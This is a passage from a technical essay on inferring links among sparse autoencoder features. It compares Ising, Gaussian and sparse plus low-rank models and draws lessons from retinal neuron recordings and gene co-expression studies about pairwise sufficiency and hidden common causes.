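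The correlation of strengths over all tokens is about 0.5, which mixes both relationships. The Gaussian model therefore keeps some information about how the features divide the concept between them. But a single number for the pair isn't enough to tell that the features tend to be active together and that, when both are active, one tends to be weaker when the other is stronger. An analyst could first fit an Ising model to the on/off data and then examine the strengths within each group.

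The Ising model also takes more computing. Inverting the Llama dictionary's covariance matrix requires about 35 trillion operations, which takes seconds on modern hardware. A logistic regression can skip the zeros in 0/1 data, a shortcut Broderick and colleagues used for neurons. A pass through a million tokens then involves 64 million active entries for each regression, or about 2 trillion for all 32,768. With 100 passes at each of 20 penalties, the total is roughly 120 times as many operations as the inversion, which is still feasible. The graphical lasso needs more computing than the inversion but less than the Ising model. More elaborate versions of mean-field and pseudo-likelihood fitting exist, but according to *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition* (2025), they do not perform much better.

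### Is the Gaussian model wrong enough to matter?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the Gaussian approach is misspecified for SAE codes, meaning that the codes could not have come from the kind of distribution it assumes. The estimated graph would therefore be inconsistent, or wrong even with unlimited text. This warning is correct in general, but Loh and Wainwright proved that it doesn't apply to on/off data in which each unlinked pair of variables is separated by a single other variable.

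A misspecified model can still rank pairs usefully, which may be enough for someone who only wants the strongest links. In the version of the Spanish football example where A and B occasionally fire without both topics, both models falsely link A and B but rank that link below the real ones. The false partial correlation is more than half the size of those between the word features and the topics, while the false Ising coupling is less than a twentieth of the real ones. The Ising model therefore leaves much more room for noise and an imperfect threshold.

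It is unclear how often that margin would matter in a real dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with decoder similarity, conditional probability, ordinary correlation and PMI on Llama features, but not with partial correlation or the graphical lasso. Their results show that the Ising model can beat ordinary correlation, but not whether it beats the Gaussian methods it would replace.

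## Whether pairwise statistics are enough

A fitted Ising model matches the firing rate of each feature and the co-activation rate of each pair, but it has to predict how often three or more features fire together, and those predictions can be wrong. Neuroscientists first faced this problem when they began recording dozens of neurons at once and asked whether pairwise statistics could explain the activity of a whole population.

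### Ten cells at a time

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues tested whether pairwise statistics are enough in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006). They showed films of natural scenes to a salamander retina and recorded 40 of its ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. They divided about an hour of activity into 20-millisecond windows and marked each cell as firing or silent in each window. Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, with 90% of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet about ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, which would happen about once every three weeks if the cells were independent.

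Ten cells have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, few enough to measure how often each occurs. The team therefore fitted a pairwise model, with 55 parameters, to each of 250 groups of ten cells. Let $S_1$ be the entropy of a model with independent cells, $S_2$ that of the pairwise model and $S_{\text{true}}$ that of the data. Then $S_1 - S_{\text{true}}$ measures all the correlation in the group, of whatever order, and the pairwise model's share of it is

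$$\frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1 - S_{\text{true}}} \approx 0.9.$$

The share was similar for other films and for guinea pig retinas, and it exceeded 95% for cortical neurons grown in a dish. In the same year, Shlens and colleagues found that a pairwise model also fitted recordings from primate retinas well, even when it coupled only adjacent cells.

### Why small groups fit anyway

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that a small enough group of rarely firing cells will fit a pairwise model whatever the truth is. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when a model's distribution equals the true one, and divided the pairwise model's error by that of the independent model:

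$$\Delta_N = \frac{D(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_{\text{pair}})}{D(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ind}})}$$

A $\Delta_N$ of 0 means the pairwise model is exact, and 1 means it is no better than assuming independence. The 90% above corresponds to a $\Delta_N$ of 0.1.

Let $\delta$ be the average probability that a cell fires in a window. If $N\delta$ is small, most windows contain no active cell or just one. The independent model goes wrong mainly in windows with two active cells. The number of pairs grows as $N(N-1)$ and each pair coincides with a probability of order $\delta^2$, so

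$$D(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ind}}) \approx g_{\text{ind}}\, N(N-1)\,\delta^2.$$

The pairwise model gets those windows right by construction. Its first errors come from windows with three active cells:

$$D(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_{\text{pair}}) \approx g_{\text{pair}}\, N(N-1)(N-2)\,\delta^3.$$

The factors $g_{\text{ind}}$ and $g_{\text{pair}}$ depend on how strongly pairs and triplets are correlated but not on $N$. Dividing gives

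$$\Delta_N \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}\,(N-2)\,\delta.$$

Every true distribution produces this straight line at first. With more cells, the error may level off or keep rising towards 1, and we can't predict which from the straight part. The straight part ends at around $N_c = 1/\delta$ cells, where on average one cell is active per window. Schneidman and colleagues' groups of ten cells had an $N\delta$ of about 0.35, so for their data it would end near 29 cells.

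They had also extrapolated the total correlation, which grew roughly as $N^2$ up to 15 cells. At that rate, the population's entropy would fall to zero at about 200 cells. They knew that a real retina could not be limited to a single activity pattern, but they concluded that networks of this size must be very strongly ordered. However, the extrapolated entropy peaks at about 100 cells and then falls, and Roudi and colleagues point out that adding a cell can never lower a population's entropy.

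The results of Shlens and colleagues may generalise better to larger populations. When only neighbours are coupled, $K\delta$ must be small, where $K$ is the number of neighbours per cell, and $K\delta$ doesn't grow with the population.

### From ten features to a dictionary

The crossover that Roudi and colleagues described for neurons depends only on firing probability, so it is easy to calculate for SAE features. The Llama dictionary's mean firing rate of 1/512 puts it at about 512 features. If ten features with this rate were independent, three or more of them would fire on the same token about once in a million tokens. With 50 features, this would happen on about 136 tokens in a million, and with 512, on about 8% of all tokens. A pairwise model of ten or 50 such features can hardly fail, so its success is not evidence that one would work for the full dictionary, where 64 features are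 active on an average token.

The crossover also depends on the unit of text. Features are active in a far larger share of 256-token blocks than of single tokens, so counting by block could lower the crossover to as few as two or three features. Counting by token makes a pairwise model look better, but it ignores the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Roudi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for short time windows.

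Comparing the Ising model's fitted couplings with PMI helps show whether the fit is informative. Well below the crossover, a pair's coupling is roughly its PMI in natural logarithms, as it is for two rare features considered alone. If all the fitted couplings match PMI this closely, the model has added almost nothing to the raw co-activation counts.

The figure of 512 applies to features picked roughly at random. Closely related features leave the simple regime in much smaller groups, because the expansion assumes that pairs don't coincide far more often than chance predicts. In the topic example from earlier sections, on average only 0.22 of the three features T, A and B are active per token. But A and B have a PMI of 1.97 in natural logarithms and a coupling of exactly 0, so the approximation fails completely. A good pairwise fit to ten related features is therefore a real test of those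 ten, but not of the other 32,758.

### Larger populations

By 2009, Tkačik and colleagues had fitted the pairwise model to all 40 cells of the salamander recording. The cells fired in about 2.4% of windows, which puts the crossover at 42 cells, just above the population's size. The model predicted a 0.502 probability that all 40 were silent, against a measured 0.550, and it overestimated large triplet correlations by about 7%. These errors are small for a model with 820 parameters, none of them fitted to triplets. In reply to Roudi and colleagues, the team also showed that replacing properly fitted couplings with the PMI approximation made the error about a hundred times larger in groups of only ten cells, so even groups this small were outside the regime where a good fit is automatic.

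The pairwise model did worse as populations grew. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, modelled up to 120 cells. At 100 cells, the pairwise model's estimate of how often the whole population was silent was off by nearly a factor of three, while the independent model's was off by a factor of about twenty.

Adding a parameter for every triplet of the 100 cells would have meant about 162,000 more parameters, and the Llama dictionary has 5.9 trillion triplets. The team instead made the model match how often exactly $K$ cells fire together, for every $K$, regardless of which cells they are. This added only about 100 parameters to the pairwise model's 5,050 and roughly halved the error on triplet correlations. TopK codes are an extreme case of the problem this addresses, because they fix the number of active features,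 which no finite couplings can do.

The couplings stayed roughly the same after the correction, which may be the most useful result for anyone looking for groups. The pairwise model was wrong about how often whole patterns occur but roughly right about which cells were linked. We don't know whether the same would hold for SAE features, since a dictionary is hundreds of times larger than the set of cells.

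### A good fit with the wrong links

Merchan and Nemenman (2015) argue in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* that pairwise models can also work when coincidences are far from rare. They simulated random networks of 10 to 22 on/off variables that had only three-way or only four-way interactions, and fitted a pairwise model to each. The error rarely exceeded 0.3 bits per variable on a scale from 0 to 1. It approached zero when strong, dense interactions left the network with few likely states. In such networks the variables formed clusters that switched together, so a pairwise link to one representative was enough to determine each member's state.

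Their simplest example shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a pairwise model's couplings show direct dependence, which is a problem for graph-finding. Let variables 1 and 2 be fair coins. Variable 3 is on when exactly one of 1 and 2 is on (an XOR gate), and variable 4 is on when exactly one of 2 and 3 is on. Variable 4 then always equals variable 1. A pairwise model represents this perfectly with a link between 1 and 4, which share no gate, and has no links for the gates. If the gates make occasional errors, 1 and 4 are conditionally independent given 2 and 3, but the pairwise model still links only 1 and 4.

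Merchan and Nemenman doubt that their mechanism explains the retinal results, because real neurons fire more rarely and are less correlated than the simulated variables. The same doubt applies to SAE features. At a mean firing rate of 1/512, the entropy can't exceed about 0.02 bits per feature. This limit is low because features are usually off, so low entropy isn't evidence that they are strongly coupled.

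### Choosing the few correlations that matter

Another way to handle the size of the problem is to match only some of the pairs. In *Minimax entropy*, Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) look for the limited set of correlations that is most informative. For each set, they build the maximum-entropy model that matches it. This model's divergence from the true distribution equals its entropy minus the true entropy, so the best set is the one whose model has the lowest entropy.

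Searching every possible set of links is infeasible, but if loops are not allowed, the links form a tree, and a standard algorithm can quickly find the best tree from pairwise counts alone. This works because the information in a tree is the sum of the mutual information of its linked pairs. For a somewhat larger class of networks, with about $2N$ links and some loops, the model can still be calculated exactly, but the search for links is greedy and may miss the best set.

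Carcamo and colleagues report results for 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. The best trees used 0.02% of the correlations and reduced the entropy by 9% relative to independent neurons. The larger networks used 0.04% and reduced it by 11%, while random networks of the same size barely reduced it. Schneidman and colleagues' 90% is a share of the total correlation, so these figures are not comparable with it. Nobody can measure the total correlation of 10,000 neurons directly, so the 11% reduction could be most of it or a small part.

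A tree for the Llama dictionary would have 32,767 links, about 0.006% of all pairs. It would handle the legal example well, joining "court" and "judge" to the legal feature and not to each other. But the criterion favours duplicate features over mutually exclusive ones. Two identical features that fire on 0.1% of tokens share about 8,000 times as much information as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do, so a tree is unlikely to contain the negative links that identify a shattered concept.

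### A concept that needs two others

Three-way dependence among features arises most naturally when one concept requires two others, as in the Spanish football example. Suppose features for Spain and for football each fire on 10% of a million tokens, independently of each other. A feature for La Liga, Spain's football league, fires on half of the tokens where both are on and on 0.1% of all other tokens. The closest pairwise model gets the combinations wrong:

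| La Liga feature fires with | Tokens | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and football | 5,000 | 4,279 |
| Spain only | 90 | 811 |
| Football only | 90 | 811 |
| Neither | 810 | 89 |

In the data, Spain multiplies the odds that the La Liga feature fires by 999 when football is also present, and has no effect otherwise. An Ising model must use the same factor whether or not football is present, and the fitted factor is 82. A model with a third-order term, $K_{abc}\,s_a s_b s_c$, would fit the data exactly, with $K = \ln 999 \approx 6.9$ and no separate coupling between La Liga and either topic.

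The pairwise model also gives Spain and football a coupling of −0.54, although they are independent in the text as a whole. This coupling partly reflects a real dependence. The La Liga feature fires on half of the tokens the two topics share, so on tokens where it is off, the topics coincide only about half as often as chance predicts.

A clustering method would still group the three features, which is correct if the aim is only to find related features. But the description of the group would be misleading, because two positive couplings and one negative one give a signed cohesion of 1/3. That value suggests dilution, even though the features do not divide up a continuous quantity.

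A pairwise model can also miss a three-way dependence entirely. Suppose three features each fire on 1% of a million tokens, and each pair coincides 100 times, as chance predicts, but whenever two are on, the third is too. All three fire together 100 times when independence predicts once, yet every coupling is zero. This should be rare in practice, because a concept that makes three features fire together normally raises the pair counts too. To cancel that increase exactly, the pairs would have to coincide less often than chance on other tokens. Any pairwise measure would also detect an XOR of two sparse features. If two features fire independently on 0.2% of tokens each, a third that fires when exactly one of them does would be on about 99.8% of the time that either one fires.

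The neural evidence suggests that strong three-way effects are uncommon. When Lynn modelled each neuron in mouse hippocampus as a logistic regression on selected inputs, the models failed to predict only 0.15% of triplet correlations to within experimental error. But he tested randomly chosen triplets, so a few strong three-way dependencies would barely have affected the percentage. Three-way effects can also come from outside the recorded cells, through input that several of them share, which Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014) studied with circuit models in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*

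## Common input that no feature records

Holding the other features fixed removes the effect of a shared cause only if at least one of them records it. Neuroscientists call an unmeasured shared cause "common input". For example, two unconnected neurons will fire together if an unrecorded neuron drives both. For SAE features, the unrecorded cause could be the topic of the text, the website it came from, or part of the activation vector that the dictionary represents badly.

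### Deleting the topic

When the data include the topic feature T, the partial correlation and the coupling between word features A and B are both zero. If we delete T's column, no other feature remains to hold fixed, so the partial correlation becomes the ordinary correlation, 0.39, and the coupling rises to 3.0.

Other word features can partly replace the missing topic. Suppose $p$ features behave like A and B, so that every pair has a correlation of $r = 0.39$. The partial correlation of any pair, given the other $p-2$, is

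$$\rho = \frac{r}{1+(p-2)\,r}.$$

| Word features | False links | Partial correlation of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.02 |

A hidden cause that affects only two or three features is more troublesome than one that affects many, because it produces strong links that look like real ones. A hidden cause that affects 50 features produces many weak links, most of which a penalty or a threshold would remove.

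The missing topic also creates a three-way dependence. With three word features and no T, A and B have an odds ratio of about 25 when the third feature is off and 1.7 when it is on, because the third feature's firing already makes the topic likely. An Ising model has to use the same ratio in both cases. A poor fit to triplets can therefore indicate a hidden cause, but a good fit doesn't rule one out.

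### A hidden variable that fits perfectly

Some hidden variables produce exactly the same data as an Ising model. Suppose each feature $i$ in a group has a number $a_i$, and the coupling of each pair is the product of their numbers:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

Since $s_i$ is 0 or 1, $s_i^2 = s_i$, and the pairwise terms are what remains of a square after removing its diagonal:

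$$\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, s_i s_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i a_i s_i\Big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2 s_i$$

A standard Gaussian integral turns the exponential of a square into an average over a new variable $\theta$:

$$e^{u^2/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int e^{-\theta^2/2 + u\theta}\, d\theta$$

Setting $u = \sum_i a_i s_i$ gives

$$p(s) \propto \int e^{-\theta^2/2} \prod_i e^{(h_i - a_i^2/2 + a_i\theta)\, s_i}\, d\theta.$$

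For a fixed $\theta$, the expression inside the integral has a separate factor for each feature, so the features are independent. Each fires with probability

$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(h_i - a_i^2/2 + a_i\theta)\big)}.$$

The couplings have disappeared, and one hidden variable, $\theta$, now accounts for all the dependence. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) traces this step to a lecture by the mathematician Mark Kac. Psychologists use the resulting model to score tests, where $\theta$ is a person's ability and each $s_i$ is a right or wrong answer. The variable $\theta$ is exactly Gaussian only within each on/off pattern, with variance 1 and mean $\sum_i a_i s_i$, but its overall distribution is close to a standard Gaussian for a group that is off on nearly every token.

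Any three positive couplings fit this form, with $a_1 = \sqrt{J_{12}J_{13}/J_{23}}$ and similar formulas for the other two. Larger groups may need more hidden variables. We can choose the diagonal of the coupling matrix freely, because changing it only shifts the fields, and a large enough diagonal makes all the eigenvalues non-negative. Kruis and Maris show that the model is then equivalent to one with a hidden variable for each nonzero eigenvalue. However much data we have, we therefore can't tell from a block of positive couplings whether its features influence one another or share a cause.

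Negative couplings are no more conclusive. If seven weekday features all exclude one another equally, one hidden variable with eight values, one for each day and one for tokens that name no day, would explain the exclusion. It would take at least six Gaussian hidden variables to do the same. A single $\theta$ can't make even three features exclude one another, since at least two of the three numbers $a_i$ must have the same sign.

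Kruis and Maris describe selection as a third possible mechanism. Independent features can become coupled if a filter selects pages for a text collection based on the combination of features each page contains.

Psychologists have long debated whether depression causes insomnia and fatigue or whether the symptoms cause one another. Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2017) show in *Estimating psychopathological networks* that a sparse graph needn't favour the second view. They simulated 19 symptoms caused by two correlated disorders, plus a few extra factors for symptoms that overlapped or excluded each other. With ten million simulated people, the fitted Ising model was dense. With 1,000 people, IsingFit found the two clusters but set many of the real couplings to zero, and the rest varied widely in strength. An analyst could have concluded that only certain symptoms were linked. The sparsity of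 the Gemma Scope graphs is equally weak evidence against shared causes, because the lasso penalty favours sparse graphs.

### Neurons that share input

Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, studied model neurons that share input and have no effect on one another. When all cells are alike, the input to cell $i$ is

$$x_i = \gamma + \sqrt{\lambda}\; c + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; t_i,$$

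where $c$ is a Gaussian signal common to every cell and $t_i$ is a Gaussian signal private to cell $i$. The cell fires if $x_i$ is positive. The constant $\gamma$ sets the firing rate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared input.

At a firing rate of 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, a pairwise maximum-entropy model explains 98.7% of the dependence among five such cells. In the limit of large populations, it explains 57%. Schneidman and colleagues measured 90% in groups of ten retinal cells. Since five cells that never interact can exceed that figure, the retinal result is not evidence that the cells influence one another.

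In large populations, the pairwise model also underestimates how often the whole population is silent, as it did in the salamander recordings. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (Leen and Shea-Brown, 2013) reports similar failures in more realistic model neurons, whose voltage builds up over time until they fire. At the same firing rate and correlation, the pairwise model was close for small populations but clearly wrong beyond about 30 cells.

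Recordings from real cells are also compatible with a large shared component. *Theory of population coupling and applications to describe high order correlations* (Huang, 2016) models each of 40 salamander retinal cells as coupled only to the summed activity of the others. The model has 80 parameters, compared with 820 in a full pairwise model, but it predicted 74% of the pairwise correlations to within 0.007. Many retinal correlations are themselves tiny, so this margin is less strict than it sounds.

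Unrecorded neurons distort the inferred connections more when they supply more input. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* tested three methods on simulated networks of 1,000 neurons, using activity from only 20 of them. All three worked well when each pair of neurons had a 10% chance of being connected, and less well at 30%, where the observed neurons shared more input. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, propose recording many different subsets of a network briefly, one after another, to reduce the bias. SAE researchers don't need this workaround, since they can record every feature on every token.

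Recording every variable does not prevent errors if the statistical model is wrong. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) simulated a ring of neurons and varied the strength of their connections. When connections were strong, even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell inferred links between highly correlated cells that were not connected, because the model used for inference did not match the network's real dynamics. The regression in the Spanish football example fails in the same way, because both topics are in the data but it can't represent their joint effect.

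Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network's activity to push it far from its usual state. According to Medical Xpress's *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they found that simple correlations from the disturbed network could be more accurate than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity. The closest equivalent for SAE features might be text that breaks up the usual combinations, such as a legal judgment about football.

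### What "direct" can mean within one layer

Features in the same layer can't excite or inhibit one another as neurons can, because the encoder computes them all from the same activation vector. Switching one off therefore leaves the others on that token unchanged. (Under TopK, whether a feature is included in the code depends on the values of the others, but the activation vector still determines which are included.) A feature can influence features in later layers, including those on later tokens.

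The activation vector determines the whole code, so once we know it, no feature provides further information about another. Every coupling within a layer therefore reflects common input, in the sense that all the dependence comes through the activation vector. Calling a coupling "direct" can only mean that the other features in the fit do not account for it.

Features may fire together because they represent parts of the same concept or because their concepts often appear in the same text, and Bhalla and colleagues want to separate these two cases. Both involve a shared cause. In the first, it is the concept and its current value, such as the temperature. In the second, it is whatever brings the two concepts together, such as a weather report that mentions both temperature and a day of the week.

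The Ising model doesn't distinguish between kinds of cause. It removes a link if other features record the cause, and otherwise keeps it. This can lead to two kinds of error. A topic that no feature records leaves false links between concepts, and a feature that fires on the whole of a concept can absorb the positive links among the features that represent its parts.

Bhalla and colleagues say that the couplings capture direct interactions and that indirect correlations are "factored out by construction". This is true of correlations that run through other features, if the fit includes those features and the data follow an Ising model, but not of correlations due to a hidden topic. They themselves mention topic as a possible hidden cause when they explain the problem with covariance.

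The synthetic benchmark doesn't test the claim for hidden topics either. Each data point combines four shapes, such as circles and spheres, drawn at random from 48. Every pair of shapes is equally likely to appear together, so nothing in the benchmark corresponds to a topic. The Ising model's success there shows that it can find features that share a shape, but not that it can separate shapes that often occur together. A version in which some shapes tended to appear together would be a fairer test.

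Real text has many shared causes of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) compares SAEs with latent Dirichlet allocation, a classic model of documents that gives each document its own mixture of topics. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. No word affects any other, so all the co-occurrence in a document comes from its hidden mixture. Real writing is more complex, but the model shows how much structure can arise without direct links between words.

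Other shared causes come from how people assembled the data. In Tulu, a dataset for training chat models, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation between mathematics and hope. The two have no obvious connection, so a stock phrase or template in the mathematics examples probably explains the correlation. A dictionary may have features for mathematics and for hope but none for that phrase or template.

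### Features left out of the fit

Leaving a feature out of the analysis can make it a hidden cause. Suppose an analyst drops every feature that fires on more than 8% of tokens, assuming that common features are uninformative. T fires on 10% of tokens and A and B on about 6% each, so the analyst removes T but keeps A and B, and the false link between A and B returns. Screening by correlation is safer in this case. A has a correlation of 0.62 with T and 0.39 with B, so any list of candidates for A that includes B also includes T. But correlation screening can still miss a cause that works only in combination with another.

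Retraining the SAE can also change which causes are hidden, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds share only some of their features. If one dictionary has a topic feature and another doesn't, A and B could be linked only in the dictionary without it, even though the language model and the text are the same. Comparing graphs across dictionaries would expose some of these links, but not those due to a cause that every dictionary misses. Some causes may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is about 14% of the variance for the Llama dictionary.

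Binarising the codes discards how strongly each feature fires, and that strength can be another hidden common cause. Suppose a topic feature is strong on half of the tokens where it fires and weak on the other half. Two word features each fire with probability 0.8 when it is strong, 0.2 when it is weak and 0 when it is off, independently of each other at each level. Among the tokens where the topic feature is on, both word features fire 34% of the time, each fires without the other 16% of the time, and neither fires 34% of the time. Their odds ratio is $(0.34/0.16)^2 \approx 4.5$, so they have a coupling of 1.5 even with the binarised topic feature in the model. Using the topic feature's strength as a predictor would remove this link.

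### Sparse plus low-rank models

One remedy is to estimate the effect of hidden variables without identifying them. In *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010), Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky start from the fact that, for Gaussian data, the precision matrix of the observed variables is the difference of two matrices:

$$\Theta_{\text{obs}} = S - L$$

Here $S$ holds the direct links that would remain if the hidden variables were also in the data, and $L$ is the effect of leaving them out. The rank of $L$ is at most the number of hidden variables. In the topic example without T, the split is

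$$\begin{pmatrix} 21.2 & -8.3 \\ -8.3 & 21.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 29.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 29.5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 8.3 & 8.3 \\ 8.3 & 8.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right correctly has a zero for A and B, and the second has rank 1, for the one missing topic. To estimate the two parts, the method minimises

$$-\log\det(S-L) + \operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma(S-L)\big) + \lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1 + \operatorname{tr} L\big),$$

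where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance matrix, $S-L$ must be positive definite and $L$ must have no negative eigenvalues. The penalty on $S$ favours few links, and the penalty on $L$ favours few hidden variables.

With only two features, the data can't determine this split, because a direct link between A and B would fit just as well. *Discussion* (2012), a commentary on the method, explains that a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank, so the method has to assume that each hidden variable affects many observed ones. It therefore works best for removing broad topics, which cause many, mostly weak links, and worst for removing narrow causes that produce a few strong links.

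The method also needs a lot of data. Another commentary titled *Discussion* (2012) reports a small simulation with as many samples as variables. Including the low-rank part did not improve on an ordinary sparse estimate, even though hidden variables were present. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse plus low-rank estimate to narrow the search for causal graphs. When hidden causes were present, this improved a combined score for false and missed links by only 3.1% over an earlier method, but cut the running time by 77%. The method assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise, neither of which fits SAE codes.

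For on/off data, the equivalence derived above suggests adding a low-rank matrix to a sparse matrix of couplings. *Bayesian inference for low-rank Ising networks* (Marsman, Maris and colleagues, 2015) fits the low-rank part alone through its hidden variables, which avoids computing $Z$. But Epskamp and colleagues found that a purely low-rank fit missed the negative links between mutually exclusive symptoms and produced many false links when the true network was sparse.

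A functional group may itself look like a hidden variable. If 50 diluted features all respond to temperature, their shared dependence could end up in $L$, and the group would disappear from the sparse graph. An analyst would have to search both matrices and then decide whether each hidden variable was a concept in the model or a topic in the text.

### Conditioning on the text

Another remedy is to measure possible causes and add them to the model. For neurons, the obvious candidate is the stimulus. Granot-Atedgi, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Stimulus-dependent maximum entropy models of neural population codes*, showed a ten-second flickering film 726 times to a salamander retina and recorded 100 cells. They let each cell's field depend on the stimulus $u$ but kept the couplings constant:

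$$p(s \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(u)\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

Including the stimulus in the model tended to make the couplings smaller, but they kept the same signs and roughly the same order, which is encouraging if the main goal is to rank pairs. However, the model captured only part of each cell's response to the film, so some of the film's effect probably remained in the couplings. The film was also only a uniform flicker, and text varies in many more ways.

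With SAE features, $u$ could include the current token, its position and the document it comes from. A nodewise logistic regression can include these as extra predictors, but it is hard to decide how much to include. A retina responds slightly differently each time it is shown the same film, and this variation can reveal links that the film doesn't explain. A language model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so conditioning on the whole text would leave no variation to analyse.

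Even conditioning on the token can remove too much. A feature that fires only on "Monday" is constant once we know the token, so its negative link to a "Tuesday" feature would disappear from the graph. Conditioning on position is safer because it needs few parameters and few concepts depend on position. Conditioning on the document would remove many topic links, but a feature with the Llama dictionary's mean firing rate fires only about twice in 1,000 tokens, too rarely to estimate a separate field for each document. Broad labels for subject and source would be easier to estimate, and would work much like the adjustments geneticists make for tissue and laboratory batch.

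Combining all these corrections in one model is not necessarily safer. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined models with separate terms for the stimulus, the recorded neurons and hidden influences. The usual fitting procedures often attributed effects to the wrong terms, which caused systematic errors, not just noise. Choosing which terms to include before estimating their size reduced these errors.

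A simpler check would be to shuffle each feature's activations only within documents, rather than across the whole sample as the LessWrong post's control did. This would preserve how often each feature fires in each document, so the choice of document alone could explain any links that still appeared in the shuffled data. The check would not detect causes that change partway through a document, such as a switch from prose to code.

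## What gene-network inference learned about confounding

Geneticists were inferring networks from correlated measurements long before sparse autoencoders existed, and shared causes have repeatedly misled them. A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, and some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. Researchers measure the expression of thousands of genes in many samples and try to work out which genes regulate which. Their table has a row for each sample and a column for each gene, much like the table of SAE codes. Like SAE researchers, they often care more about groups of genes, called modules, than about single links.

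The comparison between genes and features has limits. Genes act on one another, so an experimenter can check a link by disabling one gene and measuring the other, whereas features in the same layer never affect one another. Genetics also has far fewer samples than we have tokens. One well-known dataset for the bacterium *E. coli* has 805 samples for 4,297 genes, or about 0.2 per gene, while a million tokens provide about 30 per feature for the Llama dictionary. Having so few samples probably explains some of the poor results in genetics, but confounding would remain even with unlimited samples.

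### From correlations to networks

Many co-expression studies start from ordinary correlations. A popular method, weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), clusters genes that correlate with one another and with the same other genes. It does not try to remove indirect links, so it resembles clustering features by phi or Jaccard overlap.

ARACNE, which Margolin and colleagues introduced in 2006, removes the weakest link in every triangle of linked genes. It measures links by mutual information, which is how many bits one variable reveals about another. If A and B are related only through T, they can't share more information with each other than either shares with T. In the single-topic example, the two word features each share 0.15 bits with the topic but only 0.05 with each other, so ARACNE deletes the link between them. It also gets the Spanish football example right, where partial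 correlation fails, because the word features share 0.09 bits with each other and 0.14 with each topic. But if three features captured a concept and all depended directly on one another, ARACNE would still delete one of the three links unless its tolerance setting spared it.

Schäfer and Strimmer (2005) made partial correlation usable with fewer samples than genes. They multiply every correlation by $1-\lambda$, which makes the correlation matrix invertible, and estimate the best $\lambda$ from the data:

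$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{a\neq b}\operatorname{Var}(r_{ab})}{\sum_{a\neq b} r_{ab}^2}$$

The numerator is the estimated sampling noise in the correlations, so noisier data lead to more shrinkage. Like the graphical lasso penalty, shrinkage can create false links. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the partial correlation of A and B in the topic example rises from 0 to about 0.05.

Lezon and colleagues (2006) fitted a pairwise maximum-entropy model to yeast genes during metabolic oscillations. The model is Gaussian because expression levels are continuous. *Recent advances in accelerated discovery through machine learning and statistical inference* (Jadrich, Lindquist and Truskett, 2017) describes the resulting network. Seven genes were hubs, each with at least six of the 110 strongest links, and all seven corresponded to proteins important for nutrient signalling. This makes the hubs plausible, but it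 doesn't test the individual links.

### Modules made by mixing cells

A tissue sample contains many types of cell, in proportions that vary from sample to sample. If gene $g$ has expression $m_{gk}$ in cells of type $k$, and these make up a share $w_{ks}$ of sample $s$, then its expression in the sample is roughly

$$x_{gs} = \sum_k w_{ks}\, m_{gk}.$$

Two genes that are active mainly in neurons will rise and fall together as the share of neurons changes, even if neither affects the other.

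Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020), in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, measured how much the mix of cell types affects gene expression in 114 samples of human brain cortex. They estimated the mix from marker genes, which are active mainly in one cell type, and used it to predict the expression of other genes. The estimated mix explained 68% of the median gene's variance in the brain samples, and 78%, 48% and 43% in three blood datasets. In data from single cells of one type, where there is no mix to vary, the same method explained only 4% on average. Clusters rich in marker genes contained 49% of all links in the brain coexpression network.

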